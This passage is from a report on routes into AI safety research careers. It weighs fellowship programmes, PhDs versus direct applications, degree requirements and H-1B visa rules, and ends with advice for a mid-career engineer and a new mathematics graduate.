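OpenAI may have turned down other applicants who spent six weeks on the same papers as Ziegler, but they would not have been interviewed on a podcast. Successful careers show that this route exists, but measuring how often it works would require counting everyone who tried it.

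The entry programmes could compare the applicants they accept with those they reject, because they keep applicants' scores and contact details. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, had published. None had followed up the people it rejected or published any other comparison group.

Without a comparison group, a programme's success rate may mostly reflect how well it chooses people. In a survey of former MATS fellows, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this determined might well have gone into safety research anyway. The same could be true of the fellows Anthropic hired.

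She proposes comparing applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected. Small differences in score mean little near the cutoff, so the two groups should have been about equally promising. If many more of the accepted group were working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably caused the difference. Most cohorts are too small for a clear result, so several programmes would have to pool their data. A member of the MATS team replied that MATS mainly aims to speed strong people into safety careers and deliberately picks the strongest applicants. That may be a sensible use of its money, but it makes the success rate even less useful to an ordinary applicant.

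### What happened when other firms dropped degree requirements

Researchers have measured the effect of a similar change at ordinary companies. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) studied about 11,300 roles for which large American employers had stopped requiring a bachelor's degree. *Skills-Based Hiring*, their study for the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, used online career histories to compare whom the employers hired before and after the change.

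The share of new recruits without a degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points on average. Most of that rise came from the 37 percent of firms that made a lasting change. Another 45 percent hired much as before, and the remaining 18 percent hired more people without degrees for a while and then slipped back. Technology firms, including Amazon and Oracle, were over-represented among those that hired much as before, though Apple made a lasting change.

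Sigelman and colleagues suggest a reason. A hiring manager has to choose between particular people, usually in a hurry, and a degree is a quick way to judge who is the safer choice. Removing the degree requirement from the advertisement doesn't change that. The same could easily happen at an AI lab when two strong candidates apply for a research post and only one has a PhD.

The comparison has limits, since the study covered bachelor's degrees and large employers of every kind. Outsiders cannot make a similar comparison for Anthropic, which has not published what share of its technical staff had PhDs before it adopted its policy, or whether it ever had a different policy.

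Sigelman and colleagues found that at firms that did change their hiring, workers without degrees had a retention rate 10 percentage points higher than those with degrees. Employers may have chosen well, but some of these workers may have stayed because other firms still wanted a degree.

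## Whether to take a PhD or apply directly

Advice to newcomers has tended to depend on which skills the labs were short of at the time. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, March 2018), Leike, of DeepMind's safety team, recommended a PhD in machine learning to anyone in a position to do one. His team most needed people with that training or equivalent experience. Three years later, Anthropic most needed engineers, and one of its staff gave very different advice.

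### The case for applying directly

In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones told programmers that the main safety labs wanted to interview them straight away if they could write a substantial change to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch. Researchers use these libraries to build neural networks.

Jones's argument started from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before. Until then, people worried about advanced AI could do little more than predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was capable enough that it might already have some of the problems they expected in later systems, so they could run experiments. But those experiments needed hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of custom code, and few people in AI safety had worked on software of that size.

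Jones said that even prototypes now needed serious engineering, whereas many engineers imagined that researchers wrote rough ones and passed them to engineers to tidy up. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had just spent a week rewriting a protocol for communication between programs. Jones wanted engineers to apply as engineers, which Anthropic later advised on its careers page.

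Jones's test was whether someone could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major library or fix a serious bug in it. But he noted that every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before moving into AI safety. The argument therefore shows that a very good programmer can skip the doctorate, but it offers little to a beginner. Jones had meant to write a companion piece on how to reach that standard, but found the subject much harder than he expected. A self-taught web developer replied that he had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into the field.

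The test is also out of date. 80,000 Hours' 2023 career guide *AI safety technical research*, still online in August 2026, repeats it along with Google DeepMind's test of whether an applicant could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. An AI coding agent can now do much of the work in either task. Finished code is therefore weaker evidence than it was in 2021, and an applicant has to be able to explain why it works and what the results mean.

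### The case for a PhD

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, March 2024) argued that newcomers were undervaluing doctorates. The essay mainly gives the views of Adam Gleave, who finished a PhD in AI at Berkeley in 2022. He was writing for people who want to be research leads, the people who come up with ideas, pick the best ones and decide what to do when the results arrive.

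Gleave thinks people learn to judge research ideas mostly through feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, so someone working alone finds out about twice a year whether their judgement was good. An experienced supervisor can often tell at once that an idea is a dead end and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week might get this kind of feedback 200 times during a PhD. A supervisor's opinion is weaker evidence than a finished experiment, but the student also learns to predict how several good researchers would think about a problem.

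He doubts that the alternatives offer as much practice. A research engineer usually carries out other people's ideas, and small safety organisations often have junior staff who may not be good mentors. Independent researchers can work on what they like, but most need at least an hour with a mentor every other week and struggle to get it. A PhD comes with some supervision and three to five years of funding, which is long enough to try two or more ambitious projects.

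Gleave does not recommend a PhD for most jobs in AI safety. He says people who want to be excellent at running experiments will learn faster as research engineers on a great team. Even for a future research lead, an engineering job at a top safety non-profit is probably better than a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. He also concedes that a PhD teaches students very little about which results would matter for safety.

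Some people who replied were much more critical. One said that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Another, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, thought that students usually spent less than 1 percent of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. A third argued that people learn research about as well in five years as a research engineer as they do in most PhDs, and probably somewhat better. An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described getting regular advice from a manager and other researchers there, but had published papers before joining and warned others not to generalise from their experience.

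One respondent defended the PhD because it drills good habits into students even when the supervisor is mediocre. Students learn to compare a new method with a simple existing one, repeat an experiment from several random starting points, and report how uncertain the result is. The respondent often found these habits missing in safety research by people who had neither a PhD nor close mentoring, but acknowledged that universities may simply admit people who would have become good researchers anyway. This is all personal experience and doesn't measure how much a PhD adds.

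### Who gets to lead projects

In a later online discussion of self-taught engineers, some people said that DeepMind did not hire research scientists without PhDs and restricted what its research engineers could do. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, replied that the formal requirement was a PhD or equivalent practical experience, and that he could name two engineers who were leading safety projects.

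Shah agreed that the people leading projects at DeepMind tended to have PhDs. He thought this was because people with PhDs are usually better at leading projects, and he expected the same pattern at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that if he assigned the roles purely on merit, he would expect much the same people to be in charge.

Elizabeth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind, disagreed. She knew engineers there who had found it hard to lead projects because of their job title. She also knew someone without a PhD who left Google Brain, partly because it was restrictive, and went on to lead a team at OpenAI or Anthropic. Richard Ngo of OpenAI said that DeepMind had separate career ladders for scientists and engineers, with different expectations, whereas OpenAI did not officially distinguish between them. Shah still thought the main reason was that the scientists had more experience.

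But experience depends partly on opportunity. Suppose two equally able people join a lab, one as a scientist and one as an engineer. Over three years, the scientist leads three projects while the engineer builds software for other people's projects. A fair-minded manager would then choose the scientist to lead the next project, and would probably be right to. So Shah could be correct about who is better at leading today while Barnes is also correct that the job title helped make them better.

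To separate the two explanations, a lab would have to follow people with and without PhDs who had similar research records when they were hired, on teams where anyone could propose a project. No lab appears to have published such a comparison. An applicant can at least ask how many of a team's current projects are led by engineers.

### What a PhD costs in years

According to 80,000 Hours, a PhD takes four to six years, so someone who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. A top-20 machine-learning programme will probably expect applicants to have a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Applicants without these may first need to spend a year or two as a research assistant.

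AI research could change completely before then. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who sees a 60 percent chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, a student who starts in 2027 will more likely than not see this happen within about a year.

One reply to Gleave argued that a PhD can still be worth the wait. If it makes someone's research three times as good, they may achieve more in half the time. The break-even point is easy to work out. Suppose human researchers have *T* useful years left and a PhD takes five of them. The PhD pays off only if it makes each remaining year at least *T* / (*T* − 5) times as productive:

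| Useful years left | How much more productive a PhD must make each remaining year |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 2 times |
| 7 | 3.5 times |
| 5 or fewer | No improvement is enough |

This is too harsh on the PhD, because it assumes that students do nothing useful while they study. 80,000 Hours points out that a student with a good supervisor and topic may do work as valuable as what they would have done in a job, since the first years of any career are largely spent learning. Students can also drop out fairly easily if AI advances faster than expected. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks that a person's fit for a particular PhD matters more than when transformative AI arrives.

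That advice dates from 2023, when 80,000 Hours considered such AI plausible by the end of the 2030s. It is less convincing if the date is 2028 instead. Even so, Todd does not think everyone should plan for the shortest timeline. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior government official, so gives up less by spending some years on training.

A shorter degree is a possible compromise. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises that a master's is usually a better use of time than a PhD, and that starting a PhD without finishing it is sometimes worthwhile.

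### Which skills keep their value

Jones wanted engineers because large research programs were hard to write. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the ability to produce a lot of good code is less scarce.

This does not have to make engineers less valuable. Todd told Qureshi that partly automating a job often raises its pay and the number of people doing it, because the remaining tasks limit how much gets done. His example was engineers who review AI-generated code, who he said are busier and more valuable than ever. Hume's account of how his engineers at Anthropic now spend their time fits Todd's claim well.

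BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, tells experienced software engineers that they can contribute without deep knowledge of machine learning. It suggests making slow research code run faster, building dashboards and finding out why some tests failed overnight. A coding agent can now do much of this, but someone still has to notice when a result is wrong. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 tests to see whether a model misbehaves, and 100 of them time out. If the program silently drops those 100, and the model was misbehaving in them, the report will make the model look safer than it is. An engineer who has spent years maintaining unreliable systems may well think to check for this.

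Coding agents probably also make it more valuable to know which experiments are worth running, which is the skill Gleave wants people to learn from a PhD. But they weaken his argument about feedback, because someone without a supervisor can learn from their own mistakes much sooner if an agent can help them test an idea in a week instead of six months. Gleave already thought that working without a mentor was less of a disadvantage in fields with quick experiments, such as the study of models' internal computations. Agents would help much less with questions that take months of computing to answer, or that no experiment can settle.

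### When a work visa requires a degree

A foreign applicant may need a degree for a visa even if the employer does not care about one. US employers hire many skilled foreign workers on the H-1B visa, which is for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a particular specialty. Department of Homeland Security (2022) rules allow experience to replace the degree, but when immigration officials assess someone's work history, they require three years of specialised work or training for each missing year of college.

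Someone who never went to college would therefore need 12 years of experience to match a four-year degree. They would also have to show that they had worked alongside people with degrees in the specialty, and that experts or publications recognised their expertise. They could instead prove equivalence through college-level examinations or an assessment by a university official authorised to grant credit for experience.

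For an H-1B visa, the job has to qualify as well as the worker. The University of Minnesota's *H-1B Eligibility Requirements* warns its departments that a worker's relevant degree is not enough if the job does not require one. Temple University's *Specialty Occupation* adds that a vague job description or advertisement can make it harder to show that the job qualifies. In December 2024 the government changed the definition of a specialty occupation to require a degree in a "directly related" specialty. According to Cyrus Mehta's blog on immigration law, "directly related" means that the degree has a logical connection to the duties, and an employer may accept a range of fields.

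An employer that advertises a job as open to people with any background could therefore find it harder to get an H-1B visa for the person it hires. This may be one reason Anthropic's advertisements require at least a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, although Anthropic does not say so.

Visa costs could become another obstacle. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reported in September that President Trump had extended an order raising the fee for a new H-1B to $100,000. A federal judge ruled the fee illegal in June and blocked the government from collecting it, and an appeals court is reviewing that decision. The order exempts people already in the United States on student visas. If the fee survives, a foreign student at an American university will be much cheaper to hire than an equally good engineer living abroad, which is a reason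 to take an American degree apart from any research skill it teaches.

Fellowships differ too. Unlike Anthropic, MATS covers a visa for fellows who need one, the J-1 for exchange visitors.

### An engineer with eight years' experience and no machine learning

Under the requirements advertised in 2026, a software engineer who has spent eight years keeping large online services running has enough software experience to apply to Anthropic's Interpretability team or for METR's cloud infrastructure post. Performance engineering at Anthropic would suit her if she is good at making programs run fast. She would not yet qualify for Anthropic's Alignment Science team or for Redwood Research, because she has never worked on AI.

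She can start to fill that gap in her spare time. BlueDot recommends fixing problems in the open-source tools that safety researchers use, such as Inspect, a framework for testing models. It also suggests reproducing a safety paper with one change, such as running the same test on a different model. She should publish the code with a short account of what she expected, what went wrong and how sure she is of the result. That account matters more than the code, since an employer will assume that an AI wrote much of the code. Todd advises her to ask people at the organisations she likes what she should do over the next three months to become the best candidate.

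She should not begin with a PhD. It would mean a huge pay cut, and she would probably need publications to get a good place. A PhD could make sense after a year or two on a research team, if she wants to choose her own research questions and her employer will not let her. By then she might have papers and a strong reference. Gleave and colleagues also suggest that someone who starts a PhD with engineering skills can work independently sooner.

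If she is a foreigner without a degree, getting an H-1B visa will be a serious problem because her eight years of work would count as less than three years of college.

### A new graduate in mathematics

A 22-year-old with a good mathematics degree, some programming and no publications has fewer jobs to choose from, because he lacks the years of software work that most engineering posts require and the research record needed for scientist posts. If he did well in mathematics contests, he would suit a post like the one OpenAI advertised in March 2026 for a small group of recent graduates. Anthropic's performance engineering test could be another way in.

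For most people in his position, an entry programme is more realistic. The Anthropic fellowship requires no papers, and MATS welcomes applicants of all backgrounds, including those with no previous experience in AI safety, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Applications for the summer 2027 round of MATS open on 17 December 2026. Fellows get a $19,200 stipend and free housing from 1 June to 20 August, so he could try research for less than three months before committing to a five-year PhD.

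Someone applying directly needs to show that they can do research as well as pass exams. For experimental work, they could take a published result, check it against a simple alternative, repeat it from several random starting points and write up what they find. For theoretical work, they could attempt an open problem and publish the attempt. According to 80,000 Hours, the Alignment Research Center was willing to hire theorists with no research background as of 2023. It looked for original ideas on open problems, practice in proving theorems or designing algorithms, broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science, and a lot of thought about alignment. But there are few such jobs for theorists, and many of the people who do this work have PhDs.

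A PhD is a much better choice for him than for the engineer. He has no salary to give up, has more years to use the training, and has not yet had the chance to learn research elsewhere. It would be the best choice if he wants to lead research or work on theory, and a strong department offers him a supervisor who has time for him and will let him work on safety. He should talk to that supervisor's current students before accepting. If only a weak programme offers him a place, he would do better to take a fellowship or an engineering job and apply again later.

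Applicants can apply for PhDs, fellowships and jobs in the same year. Gleave and colleagues recommend this because the best offer of one kind is usually far better than a typical offer of another.
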